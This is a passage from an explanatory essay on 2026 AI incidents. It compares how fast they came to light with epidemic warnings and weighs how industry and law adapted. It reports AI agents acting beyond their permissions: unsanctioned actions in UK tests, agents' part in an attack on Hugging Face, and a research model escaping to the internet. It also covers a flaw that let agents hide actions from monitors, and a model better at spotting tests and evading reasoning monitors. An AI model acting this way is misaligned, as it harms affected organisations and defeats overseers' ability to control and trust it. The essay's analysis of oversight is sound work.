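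On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same was true of the G7's promises on epidemics, which nobody monitored. An outside auditor could make the accord more effective than those promises if companies let the auditor publish unfavorable findings.

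### How quickly anyone noticed the 2026 incidents

The table describes the delays in four incidents in general terms. The delays measure different things, because some ended when a developer found out and others when a government or the public did.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
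| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI identified its agents' part on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Late July | The public, 4 August | About a week |
| OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | 20 September | The public, by 25 September | Up to 5 days |

In Wuhan, the first public notice came 15 days after hospitals admitted the earliest patients later found to have COVID-19. Three of the four AI delays were shorter. The fourth, in the Medicare case, lasted 84 days, and the dates don't show how much of that time was spent discovering the access and how much was spent telling the government.

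The delay seems to have depended largely on whether anyone was watching. The AI Security Institute was running the tests itself. It found the behaviour in routine work the week before, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026), and changed its testing procedures at once, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity only after the Hugging Face attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

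Any hospital with a laboratory can find a new virus in its patients, but the records of what an AI agent did are mostly on its developer's computers, and the victim may see only an intruder. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

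The law does little to shorten such delays. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a break-in that causes no physical harm. The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that isn't looking for incidents has no deadline for finding them.

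### Did institutions adapt in time?

These incidents can also support the view that institutions adapt well enough without years of preparation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During that pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Governments took months to make changes on this scale in 2020. The known damage was also small compared with even a mild epidemic, so waiting for evidence had not yet done much harm.

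Amodei's call for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown also won support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

But some of this adaptation relied on earlier preparation. METR, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute already had staff who knew how to investigate AI agents, just as the NHS already had research nurses when RECOVERY began. OpenAI had another escape two months after the first, so the early repairs had not been enough.

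The pauses were long enough for quick repairs, such as closing network connections and fixing software, but other problems remained. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 21 November. Its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra showed. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release, but nobody knows how to fix either problem in an 11-day pause. Interpretability research, which has been under way for at least six years, might eventually provide a fix.
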